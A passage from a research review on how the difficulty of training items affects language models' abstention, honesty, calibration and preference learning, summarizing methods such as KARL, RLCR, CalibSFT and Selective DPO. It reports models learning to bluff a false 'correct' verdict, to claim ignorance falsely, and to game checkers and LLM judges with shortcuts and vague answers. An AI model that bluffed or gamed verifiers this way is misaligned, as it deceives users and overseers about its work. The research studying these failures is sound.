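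Under the payoff rule, the model should abstain on that one question. But the habit spreads to questions that the model can answer or could soon learn to answer. Gao and colleagues sampled answers from Llama and Qwen models and found that, among the groups that affect abstention, the most common kind contained only wrong answers and abstentions. In their training runs, correct answers dropped sharply early on. With small batches of 64 questions, the model soon abstained on every question. All its groups were then uniform, so GRPO had no gradient to undo the collapse.

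Training on many failed items doesn't always lead to this result. Wei and colleagues used the same rewards on the same Llama model, which kept answering. During training, abstentions became more common in groups with no right answer and less common in groups with at least one. The batch size and the mix of questions probably determine how great the danger is.

KARL, the method that Gao and colleagues propose, changes the reward according to the group. If any of the eight answers is right, right answers earn 1 point, while wrong answers and abstentions both lose 1. If none is right, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers lose 1. In the group with a single right answer, abstaining now gets an advantage of −0.38 instead of 0.71. Training has two stages of equal length:

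1. Half of the questions use a plain reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so groups with no right answer have no effect. The other half use the new reward.
2. All questions use the new reward, which turns persistent errors into abstentions.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on NaturalQuestions. The last column deducts one point for each wrong answer.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct minus wrong |
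|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −16.6 |
| Right or wrong only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 12.6 |
| Three-level reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 |

The second row supports a first stage that encourages answers. Accuracy on new questions rose by 17.6 points with practice, so the untrained model could have answered more of them than it did. A model that learns early to decline questions misses that practice.

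Whether KARL beats the three-level reward depends on how much a wrong answer counts against a right one. KARL gives 7.8 points more right answers but 5.2 points more wrong ones, so it comes out ahead only if a wrong answer counts less than 1.5 times as much as a right one. For Qwen2.5 7B, it gives 14.4 points more right answers and 19.1 points more wrong ones, so it does worse even when the two count equally. Gao and colleagues rank KARL first in both cases, using a reliability score that penalizes frequent abstention more heavily.

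The first stage must leave the model abstaining sometimes. When all first-stage questions used the plain reward, the model stopped abstaining and never started again in the second stage, because it produced no abstentions for the new reward to reinforce. It finished with 55.5% of answers right and 44.5% wrong.

Gao and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments that change only the difficulty of the training items. They built three training sets, on which Llama averaged about 10%, 40% and 90% correct before training, and trained it on each with the full method.

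| Untrained accuracy on training set | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 10% | 43.0% | 18.4% | 38.6% |
| about 40% | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| about 90% | 48.5% | 51.0% | 0.5% |

With the easy set, nearly every group contained a right answer, so the reward almost always penalized abstaining. The model learned to answer every question and got half of them wrong. The two harder sets gave nearly identical results, so adding difficult questions beyond a moderate share seems to help little. The hardest set presumably mixed failed items with ones the model occasionally got right, so the experiment doesn't separate the two.

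### Certain pay for a false claim

In all these experiments, the unchecked answer is "I don't know", which is usually honest on a failed item. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied the opposite case, where the unchecked answer is a false claim.

One of their tasks asks whether a short Python function is correct. The model can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails, which a program can check, or it can answer "correct", which no test can fully confirm. Half of the functions have a bug. For example, one that should compute a term of an arithmetic progression uses n − 2 instead of n − 1, and an input on which it returns 7 instead of 9 exposes the bug. Training deliberately rewards "correct" without running the hidden tests, so each buggy function stands in for one whose bug the tests would miss.

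On a buggy function, "correct" is a bluff that always earns b points. An honest attempt earns r points if the input exposes the bug, which happens with probability p. The attempt pays better on average when

p × r / b > 1

The version of GRPO used here doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so in a group of n answers with k bluffs, the expected advantage of a bluff is (n − k)/n × (b − pr), where b is the reward for a bluff, p is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and r is the reward for a successful attempt. On average, every group that contains both bluffs and attempts therefore pushes the model toward whichever has the higher expected reward. If a bluff earns 0.3 points and 73.5% of attempts succeed, a successful attempt has to earn more than 0.41 points for training to favor attempts.

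If the model can never find a function's bug, its chance of success, p, is zero. Bluffing then earns more reward than an honest attempt, however large the reward for success, so training on that item teaches bluffing. An uncertain item can teach honesty if a successful attempt earns enough reward. But training on one item also changes the model's verdicts on others, so the outcome depends mainly on the average success rate across items where the model still gives both verdicts.

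Bottman and Oblomkov tested the threshold on code, logic puzzles and grade-school math, using small models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. They measured success rates before training and counted a run as collapsed if the model ended up giving the honest verdict on at most 20% of the relevant items. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed. Most runs with a ratio below 1 collapsed, but some just below 1 recovered.

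### The checker and the lottery

Those recoveries happened because the models improved. As long as a model keeps attempting the items, training it with a checker that rewards only valid attempts raises its success rate, and with it the ratio. Honest behavior persists if the ratio passes 1 before bluffing displaces the attempts.

To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery that rewards honest verdicts at random, with a probability equal to the model's original success rate. Both give the same average reward at the start, but the lottery gives the model no incentive to improve. In the task, a logic puzzle, the model is given facts and rules and has to say whether a conclusion follows. To show that it doesn't, the model lists everything that does follow, and a program checks the list. An unproved claim that the conclusion follows always earns 0.6 points.

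At a starting ratio of 0.95, all four runs with the checker first became much less honest, then recovered to between 68% and 85% honest verdicts. All four runs with the lottery ended at 1% or below. The success rate under the checker rose from 77% to about 86%, which lifted the ratio to about 1.06. Most of the rise came from better attempts, and only about one point from avoiding difficult puzzles. The margin for recovery was narrow, though, because the runs with the checker also collapsed at a ratio of 0.80.

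A collapsed model can still, to some extent, tell puzzles whose conclusion follows from those whose conclusion doesn't. A probe trained on the model's internal activity before reinforcement learning still scored the first kind higher in 92% to 99% of random pairs. But the scores had shifted, so in many of the collapsed models the probe's original cut-off misclassified most puzzles whose conclusion doesn't follow. The ranking makes the collapse look more like dishonesty than ignorance, though it is only indirect evidence of what a model believes.

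### Paying too much for the honest verdict

Raising the pay for exposed bugs has a limit, because correct functions also shape the model's verdicts. On those, "correct" is the right answer, and training on them makes the model more likely to say "correct" about buggy functions too. The full condition for a training step to increase honesty is therefore

p × r / b > 1 + κ

where κ measures the pull from correct functions. It shrinks once the model settles on the right verdict for them, so a run just above the original threshold can first lose honesty and then regain it. Very high pay causes the reverse problem, as the model starts to call correct functions buggy. The table shows the results for a 3-billion-parameter coding model after 100 training steps, with one run per ratio.

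| Ratio pr/b | Buggy functions called buggy | Correct functions called correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39%, after falling to 0% | 97% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% |

A second model, Phi-3.5-mini, behaved much the same way. Bottman and Oblomkov had used gradients measured before training to predict a ceiling at a ratio of about 2.2. The results at ratios of 2 and 3 fit that prediction but don't locate the ceiling precisely.

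A developer needs to train on both correct and buggy functions. At a ratio of 1.25, a model trained only on buggy functions identified 92% of them after ten steps, without the early drop, but by step 30 it called every function buggy.

### "I don't know" as the easy way out

On GSM8K, the unchecked answer is again "I don't know", and collapse means the model falsely claims ignorance. Adding L to every payoff turns the earlier rule into this one. Abstaining then always earns L points and a right answer earns 1 + L, so the ratio is 1 when L = p / (1 − p). Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct got 70.1% of its attempted training problems right, so the critical penalty is 2.34.

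| Penalty for a wrong answer | Accuracy at which answering pays | Problems declined after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | at least 99% (two runs) |

The model with a penalty of 2.9 started below the required accuracy but kept answering, because practice raised its accuracy above 75% within 40 steps. With a penalty of 9.4, the model reached 77% to 80% accuracy and stopped answering. It even declined every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

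Under Chow's rule, a model should answer the problems it is sure of and decline the rest. In these runs, the model came much closer to making a single decision for all problems. Even at the penalty of 2.9, it declined only 11% of the problems it had originally solved at most five times out of eight, and 1% of the others. A well-chosen penalty therefore does not guarantee that a model learns to tell its failed items from its known ones. However, the model was small and there were few runs, and Wei's larger models seem to have separated the two kinds of items better.

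### Pay generously, then cut

Since success rates rise with practice, Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a high reward for honest attempts and cutting it once the model succeeds often enough to keep the ratio above 1 at the lower reward. On the easier logic puzzles, they trained a model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then cut the reward to a level that would have given the original model a ratio of 0.95. Over the next 100 steps, 89% to 99% of the model's verdicts were honest. Models trained at the lower reward from the start fell to between 6% and 48% honest verdicts before recovering.

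On harder puzzles, the first phase of training rewarded only answers with a valid proof or list, and raised the success rate from 66% to 77%. Three runs then switched to rewards that gave the original model a ratio of 0.92, and ended with 78% to 82% honest verdicts. Three other runs used those rewards from the start and ended with 20% to 47% honest verdicts.

The runs with a generous first phase also had more training in total, which could explain some of the difference. A control on the easier puzzles suggests that the checker isn't the only useful part of that phase. When the first phase used the lottery, the model dropped to 29% honest verdicts after the cut but recovered to 83%, even though its success rate hadn't improved. By then it had learned the right verdict for the other puzzles, so they no longer made it more likely to bluff.

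### Do hard tasks invite shortcuts?

Developers rarely reward bluffs on purpose, but a weak checker can lead them to do so by accident. If all of a model's honest attempts at a task fail but one answer passes the checker without solving it, GRPO reinforces that answer as strongly as it would a real solution. The shortcut is then the only behavior that training can reinforce, whereas on an easier task honest successes would share the reward.

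Tan's program that always returned zero was a shortcut of this kind. Gao and colleagues found another when a language model judged whether each answer was right, wrong or an abstention. The trained model began to write vague answers that the judge could count as right if they happened to contain the correct fact and as abstentions if they didn't. Gao and colleagues prevented this by first searching for phrases such as "I don't know", then sending only the remaining answers to the judge.

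*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studies tasks in which a model should infer a general rule from examples. Models trained with reinforcement learning sometimes listed the individual cases instead, which satisfied the checker, and they did so more often on more complex tasks. This pattern alone doesn't show that training on hard items causes shortcuts, because a model may have learned the shortcut on tasks of any difficulty and use it mostly where it can't find the rule. The paper's training experiments suggest that the checker is the cause, since a stricter one removed the incentive.

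To test the effect of difficulty, one would need to train two copies of a model with the same weak checker, one on easy tasks and one on hard tasks, and compare their shortcuts on the same test. The experiment with the harder logic puzzles comes closest. Both models had the same puzzles and rewards, and the one that started with the higher success rate stayed honest while the other did not. But the honest model had also trained earlier under a scheme that never rewarded bluffs, so its success rate may not be the whole explanation.

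## How does the choice of items affect calibration?

A model that declines the right questions can still mislead users about how sure it is of the answers it does give. A model's *token probabilities* and its *verbal confidence* (a stated figure such as "85%") can differ widely, so a result about one may not hold for the other.

### After instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

The token probabilities of base models are usually well calibrated, but later training tends to make them less so. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU's exam questions, using the probabilities of the four answer letters. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points, from about 6% to 19%. ECE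 rose from 6% to 38% in Gemma 3 4B, but only from 6% to 8% in Llama 3.1 70B. Verbal confidence also became less accurate in all six models. These comparisons cover each developer's whole training recipe, so they can't show which training items worsened calibration.

SFT alone has less consistent effects. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tests six models on translation, question answering and math, with 12 confidence scores based on token probabilities or on agreement between samples. It measures how well the scores rank good outputs above bad ones, which is not quite calibration. After SFT, the ranking was worse in 112 of 216 cases and better in 104. This even split may be partly an artifact, because the study may have treated high average token entropy as a sign of confidence when it is a sign of doubt. That would explain why, in all 18 combinations of model and task, the ranking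 by entropy improved by about as much as the ranking by average token probability got worse, or vice versa. Average token probability alone ranked outputs better after SFT in 13 of the 18 combinations.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards made a model more overconfident. They trained Qwen3-8B on math problems with GRPO and tested it on AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a version of ECE that counts only overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. An average of 0.88 is far too high for the probability a model assigns to a long written solution, so these figures presumably measure either the confidence the model stated or the probability it assigned to the final answer alone.

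Ma and colleagues argue that this reward drives a model to put all its probability on a single correct answer. But a model earns just as much by spreading its probability over several correct answers. The reward therefore allows certainty without requiring it, and does not encourage the model to express doubt.

### Overconfidence grows with difficulty

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models, the newest from 2025, to state their confidence in their answers to several sets of questions. The models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, but almost all were underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

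To vary difficulty alone, the researchers had the models guess the age at which a person of a given sex and current age would die. The models also stated how likely the guess was to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers took the real probability from US life tables. For the one-year margin, the models put the probability at 34.2% on average, but it was really 9.6%. The researchers also calculated the slope at which overconfidence rose with difficulty. A slope of 0 means confidence follows difficulty closely, and a slope of 1 means it hardly responds. Reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the others 0.73.

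A model can show this pattern without being overconfident in general. If its confidence responds only weakly to difficulty, it stays near some middle value while accuracy changes, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Training can change that middle value, which is how the choice of items could affect calibration.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* proposes RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1, and earns

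reward = y − (c − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted term is the Brier score of a single answer. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81, and a wrong one at 10% loses only 0.01.

If the model gets an item right with probability p, its expected Brier loss is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on c, so the loss is smallest when the model states c = p. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model cannot gain by deliberately giving a wrong answer at zero confidence. It could gain this way under some other penalties. With a logarithmic penalty, for example, an answer with an even chance of being right would have an expected reward of at best 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence would earn 0.

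RLCR also changes which items the model can learn from. Under a right-or-wrong reward, GRPO gets no signal from a group of answers that are all wrong. Under RLCR, a wrong answer at 50% confidence is penalized less than one at 90%, so the model can learn to lower its confidence on items it fails. It can also learn to raise its confidence on items it knows. In both cases, its stated confidence must vary across its samples.

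The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from two paragraphs. They kept both paragraphs for a third of the questions, removed one for another third, and removed both for the rest. The table gives ECE for verbal confidence.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | ECE on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
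| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The token probabilities of the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward were as overconfident as its stated confidence, with an ECE of 0.36, probably because it had settled on an answer while reasoning. But the token probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones in 72% of pairs, while the model's stated confidence did no better than chance and RLCR's stated confidence reached 69%. Token probabilities can therefore help distinguish right answers from wrong ones even when the same model's stated confidence does not.

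Ma and colleagues found that RLCR lowered accuracy in their own tests. They argue that in an overconfident model, the updates that raise accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration. Their method, DCPO, rewards the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, and compares the confidence partly with the pass rate of the whole group of sampled answers. On five math benchmarks, Qwen3-8B's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.435 to 0.128, and its accuracy matched that of plain GRPO.

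### What the mix of items could do

A calibration reward gives the model a reason to state p for each item, but the model can do this only if it can tell items apart. The Brier formula predicts what happens if it can't. Suppose the model states the same c for all N items in the training set. Its average loss is

(1/N) × Σ [(c − pᵢ)² + pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]

which is smallest when c equals the average pass rate. If developers select hard items and the mix averages 0.35, the model learns to state 35%. On questions that it gets right 80% of the time, it is then 45 points underconfident. A mix of mostly known items, averaging 0.95, would leave it 55 points overconfident on questions that it gets right 40% of the time. In both cases ECE on the training mix would be zero, so developers would have to test on other questions to notice the problem.

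If the model could partly tell items apart, the error would be smaller but would not disappear. Suppose the signs that an answer is right are the same in training and in use. If the model is right on 35% of the training mix and 80% of the time in use, the average odds that an answer is right are 0.54 to 1 in training and 4 to 1 in use. The model would therefore underestimate the odds in use by a factor of about 7.4. It would give about 55% confidence to an answer that deserves 90%, and 35% to one that deserves 80%. If it abstained below 50%, it would withhold the second answer.

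Models seem to be poor at predicting whether they will solve a problem. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of graduate economics problems without solving them. They could pick out the very hardest, but otherwise their ratings had little relation to how often they succeeded.

### Experiments that change the mix

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) is the closest test of the prediction. Cacioli sampled ten answers from Gemma 3 4B for each of 2,000 trivia questions. The model got all ten right on 48% of the questions and all ten wrong on 36%. Each SFT example paired the model's most common answer with a confidence level, from 5% if no sample was right to 95% if all ten were.

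The planned version kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model would not practice wrong answers. After it failed, Cacioli tried again with all 2,000 questions. The last column of the table gives the share of pairs in which the model stated more confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one, where chance would give 50%.

| Training questions | Accuracy on new questions | Answers at near-maximum confidence | Right answer ranked higher |
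|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 97.7% | 55% |
| Most common answer right | 49.6% | 98.4% | 51% |
| All 2,000 | 49.7% | 49.8% | 77% |

Almost all the targets in the filtered set were 95%. As the formula predicts, the model trained on that set kept stating high confidence on nearly every question, although it got half of them wrong. The model trained on the full set stated 5% confidence for about half of its answers and 95% for the rest, so its average confidence matched its accuracy. Neither confidence level was well calibrated, since 22% of the answers at 5% were right and 77% of the answers at 95% were right.

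Training on wrong answers apparently did no extra harm, because accuracy fell equally in both versions. When Cacioli shuffled the confidence figures among the questions, the ranking stayed at chance, so the benefit came from matching low confidence to the questions the model failed. The model was already overconfident before training, so the filtered run shows that known items failed to correct overconfidence, not that they caused it.

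In the experiment described earlier, Wang, Shi and colleagues measured token probabilities and found that calibration worsened as the share of known questions rose. Replacing one in five unknown questions with known ones was enough to worsen it. After training on known questions alone, the model's average confidence was above 85% for both right and wrong answers. After training on unknown questions, its confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

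The formula for stated confidence doesn't apply directly to ordinary SFT, which has no confidence targets. SFT pushes the probability of every target answer towards 100%, and the model gets there sooner on answers it already knows. The failed items that helped calibration were multiple-choice science questions rather than facts to recall, but they resemble the items that damaged stored facts in Gekhman's experiments.

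Developers may be able to avoid the overconfidence without removing the known items. Wang, Shi and colleagues' method, CogCalib, classifies each item as known or unknown from the model's current loss on it, and penalizes excessive confidence only on the known items. The researchers reset the loss cut-off during training to keep the labels up to date. In Llama 3 8B, CogCalib cut ECE by 57% on average compared with ordinary SFT, without lowering accuracy.

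### Setting the starting range of confidence

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce confidence figures that the model actually states. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers from three models before this training, and found fewer than 5% with a stated confidence below 50%. In a simplified version of the training, the push on each possible figure is

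push on figure i = πᵢ × (expected reward for figure i − average reward)

where πᵢ is the probability that the model states it. A figure that the model almost never states gets almost no push, even if it is the right one.

When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and two similar methods, ECE during training fell from about 25% to between 8% and 14%. But the share of pairs in which the model ranked the right answer above the wrong one also fell, from 71–74% to 64–68%. The model had learned to match its confidence to its average accuracy without learning which answers to doubt, much as predicted for a model that can't tell items apart.

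Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of SFT before reinforcement learning:

1. Sample 50 answers to each of about 37,000 math problems.
2. Set each answer's target confidence halfway between the problem's pass rate and the answer's own score of 1 or 0. If the pass rate is 40%, a right answer gets 70% and a wrong one 20%.
3. Select an equal number of answers for each of the 100 possible targets.
4. Train the model to state the target confidence after every answer, but to copy the reasoning only from right answers.

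The third step matters because 61% of the original targets were exactly 0 or 1. After balancing, 98% of the examples come from uncertain items, 1% from problems the model always failed, and 1% from problems it always solved. Half of the answers in the balanced set are right and the average target is 50%, so the model should be best calibrated on benchmarks where it gets about half the questions right. The table gives accuracy after CalibSFT and ECE for verbal confidence, all in percent.

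| Benchmark | Accuracy | ECE before training | ECE after CalibSFT | ECE after RLCR alone | ECE after CalibSFT, then RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 94.6 | 3.4 | 30.6 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 84.0 | 13.3 | 14.1 | 7.5 | 3.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 47.1 | 42.5 | 7.7 | 19.7 | 9.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 35.8 | 52.8 | 6.6 | 23.1 | 14.3 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 23.1 | 71.8 | 30.1 | 56.1 | 36.3 |
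| PopQA (obscure facts) | 21.1 | 64.1 | 25.7 | 47.9 | 32.2 |

On GSM8K, overconfidence can account for at most about 5 points of the calibration error (ECE), because the model gets nearly 95% of the questions right. At least 25 of the 30.6 points must therefore come from underconfidence. A model that stated 50% for everything would have an ECE of about 45 points, so this model could tell easy problems from hard ones to some extent. The low ECE on AIME and the higher ECE on the two factual sets also fit the prediction. A set of reasoning puzzles from LiveBench is an exception, with an ECE of 35% even though accuracy was 56%.

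This evidence is only suggestive, because the benchmarks differ in much more than pass rate. When Wang, Luo and colleagues ran CalibSFT without the balancing step, calibration error on new problems from the same source changed little. But the unbalanced mix probably had an average pass rate of around 60%, which is too close to 50% for a strong test.

RLCR removed the underconfidence on GSM8K, even though its training discarded every group of answers that were all right or all wrong. CoCA, another calibration method trained with the same filter, still had an ECE of 18.2% on GSM8K after CalibSFT, so the filter alone doesn't determine the outcome. Starting from CalibSFT cut RLCR's average ECE from 14.5% to 8.6% on the eight math benchmarks and from 31.2% to 18.2% on eight others. Without CalibSFT, RLCR's math accuracy was 65.3%, compared with 64.2% for the right-or-wrong reward, so the loss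 of accuracy that Ma and colleagues saw is not inevitable.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that the confidence models state after RLCR or DCPO training still clusters on a few values, which right and wrong answers share. Its method, CREDO, instead reads confidence directly from the model's output probabilities. The calibration loss can then act on those probabilities without waiting for the model to sample a rare confidence figure. CREDO also gives more weight to confident mistakes and unexpected successes, so training concentrates on answers where the model's confidence did not match the outcome.

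### Smaller steps on unfamiliar material

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, leave the items alone and change how far each batch moves the model. Their method, FINCH, sets

learning rate = k / √(average loss on recent batches)

where k is a constant, and caps the rate when the loss is small. They derived the rule from a proof that the damage one small step can do to old abilities is limited roughly in proportion to the learning rate times the square root of the batch's loss.

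FINCH keeps failed items in the training set and preserves their share of each update, but it makes smaller updates during a run of high-loss batches. Because it averages loss over several batches, it mostly slows early training rather than singling out particular items.

The researchers taught Qwen3-4B facts about 200 invented authors, which it could not have known beforehand. They then measured its verbal confidence on TruthfulQA. The table also includes STM, which ignores the hardest tokens during training. Brier scores range from 0 to 100.

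| Training | Questions about the authors correct | Change in TruthfulQA accuracy | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | – | – |
| Standard SFT | 83.5% | −13.9 points | +14.7 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | −2.6 points | +9.1 |
| STM | 53.8% | −0.7 points | +1.9 |

STM preserved calibration best, but the model learned almost nothing about the authors. With FINCH, the model learned as much as with standard SFT, and its calibration suffered less.

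Much of FINCH's advantage may come from avoiding errors rather than from more accurate confidence. If a model is nearly certain of every answer, its Brier score is close to its error rate, so the drop in accuracy alone could explain almost all of the 14.7-point rise under standard SFT. FINCH's Brier score rose by 9.1 points although the model lost only 2.6 points of accuracy, so its stated confidence probably became less reliable too. The experiment did not include training on facts the model already knew, so it cannot show whether unfamiliar facts caused these changes.

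## Do hard preference comparisons help or harm alignment?

A preference pair has no pass rate, because its label records only which of two answers a judge liked better. The nearest equivalent is the DPO margin, which measures how much training has raised the likelihood of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. A margin m implies a probability σ(m) that the preferred answer is better.

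| Margin | Implied probability | DPO loss | The model's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | agrees with the label |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | near a tie |
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | confidently favors the rejected answer |

The rows resemble known, uncertain and failed items, but the label on a pair is an opinion, so when the model disagrees with it, either could be wrong. Researchers often call a pair "hard" if its loss is high, so the term covers both near-ties and confident disagreements. DPO gives confident disagreements more weight, since its gradient weight keeps growing as the margin becomes more negative.

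### Dropping the hardest pairs

Every margin is zero when DPO starts, so a model has to train on some pairs before anyone can measure how hard the others are for it. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) used two measures of difficulty. One is a pair's *learned step*, the point in training after which its margin stays above 0.4, measured on pairs the model doesn't train on. They trained four models on ten different subsets of the data, and the models learned 300 test pairs in much the same order each time.

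Tracking the learned step means testing the model after every update, so for large datasets they used a cheaper measure, held-out loss:

1. Split the pairs into two random halves and train a model on each half with DPO.
2. Use each model to calculate the loss on the half it did not see.
3. Repeat with two more random splits and average the three losses for each pair.

The two measures ranked pairs almost identically, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.93.

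The researchers then trained Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on two datasets. UltraFeedback has about 61,000 machine-labeled pairs, and the Argilla set has about 7,000 higher-quality pairs. They compared training on all pairs in random order, on all pairs from easy to hard, and on only the easiest 50% or 60% in random order. In the easy-to-hard runs, performance rose, then fell once training reached the hard pairs. Shuffling the easy pairs made little difference. The gains therefore came from leaving out hard pairs, not from the order of the rest.

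The finished method, Selective DPO, trains on the easiest half of UltraFeedback. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares each model's answers to 805 requests with GPT-4 Turbo's answers. The length-controlled rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Model | Measure | SFT only | DPO, all pairs | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | win rate | 6.2% | 12.5% | 28.9% |
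| Mistral 7B | length-controlled | 8.4% | 15.1% | 27.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | win rate | 4.6% | 15.5% | 25.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | length-controlled | 6.2% | 18.2% | 24.9% |

The researchers report gains of 9 to 16 points in plain win rate. Part of this comes from longer answers, a tendency they acknowledge, and the gains are 12.0 and 6.7 points with length controlled. They took the DPO figures from an earlier paper instead of running DPO again, although their own runs under matched settings also favored the easy pairs.

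### Weak models or wrong labels?

Gao, Li and colleagues argue that the hardest preference pairs are beyond what a model can learn. Their best evidence comes from training Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on the Argilla dataset, ordered from easy to hard. Performance peaked after 64% of the pairs for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion and 81% for the 14-billion. These peaks come from curves fitted to ten runs per model, on one dataset. Because the hard pairs always came last, performance could also have peaked because the model had trained for long enough, but changing the learning rate for Mistral 7B did not delay the decline in its performance.

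Another possibility is that many hard pairs have the wrong label. The researchers tested this by flipping the labels on the hardest 40%, which did not help. That rules out most of those labels being wrong, but a substantial minority could still have been. If a quarter were wrong, flipping them all would correct that quarter and make the other three quarters wrong.

In a more selective test, a reward model decided which labels to flip. This raised Mistral's length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 15.4% and Llama's from 18.2% to 19.1%, far less than dropping the hard pairs did. But a reward model can miss bad labels, and the researchers' own examples suggest that there were some to find:

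- In the easiest pairs, the rejected answer is full of giggles and bounces in a childish voice, so a model can spot it by tone alone.
- Around the point where performance starts to fall, the labels look right but the tasks need skill. One asks for the sum of 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012, and another for a translation from Japanese into Filipino.
- Among the hardest pairs, one request is to punctuate a line about a ferry trip. The rejected answer does so. The preferred one adds a long travel description that nobody asked for.

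The paper describes this last group as "likely mislabeled". Both explanations probably hold, for different pairs. A larger model can use some pairs that a 3-billion-parameter model can't, which bad labels don't easily explain, but even the largest model did best without the last fifth. A model may also learn little from the addition problem under DPO, since it can widen the margin just by replying with a bare number.

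### A method that keeps the hard pairs

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend nearly the opposite. They take a preference-trained model and calculate its DPO margin on each pair, using an earlier version of the same model as the reference. They call this margin the implicit reward gap, and train a different model on the 10% of pairs where it is lowest. They reason that the model is unsure about pairs with a gap near zero, so those pairs should teach it the most.

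Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the signed gap, not its absolute size, so they choose the most negative gaps first, where the selecting model strongly favors the rejected answer, ahead of any tie. Yet their mathematical argument assumes gaps of zero or more, and they call negative gaps undesirable because the preference is inverted. The two methods would be compatible if this one sought near-ties and the other removed confident disagreements.

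They do not report how many of the selected pairs had negative gaps. If the selecting model disagreed with at least a tenth of the labels, all the selected pairs did. That much disagreement seems likely, because the reward models they trained on these datasets incorrectly ranked at least 22% of the pairs in a separate benchmark, RewardBench. The DPO loss rises steadily as the gap falls, so the pairs with the lowest gaps also have the highest losses, and the two methods' rankings do conflict.

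The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO.

| Dataset | Random 10% | Lowest-gap 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (human labels) | 16.6% | 17.9% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 19.6% | 20.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 17.5% | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 18.6% | 19.9% | 18.7% |

Low-gap pairs beat random ones on all four datasets, but only by about one percentage point. A win rate of 18% on 805 requests has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points, so none of the four gains is convincing on its own. A random tenth of the Skywork data also beat the full set, which suggests that training on less data itself helped there.

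One result suggests that pairs with the very lowest gaps may be bad training data. Reward models trained on the 5% of SHP with the lowest gaps scored 62.8% on RewardBench, compared with 70.6% for the lowest 10% and 68.8% for a random 10%. Having too few pairs probably wasn't the reason, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and fewer than 8,000 pairs from Skywork were enough to reach 75.9%. Wrong labels among the pairs with the lowest gaps would explain the lower score.

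The studies also differ in ways that make a direct comparison unreliable. Selective DPO measures difficulty with copies of the model being trained and keeps half the data, while Qi and colleagues use another model and keep a tenth. The choice of model matters somewhat, since a 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with a ranking from a 3-billion-parameter model than with its own. Qi and colleagues include a baseline that they attribute to the Selective DPO paper, but they describe it as selecting pairs with large policy margins and low reward-model uncertainty, which is not how Selective DPO works. On present evidence, the case for dropping the hardest pairs is stronger, because the effect is several times larger and appears in four models. Ranking pairs by the absolute gap would properly test whether near-ties help.

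### Which pairs are worth labeling?

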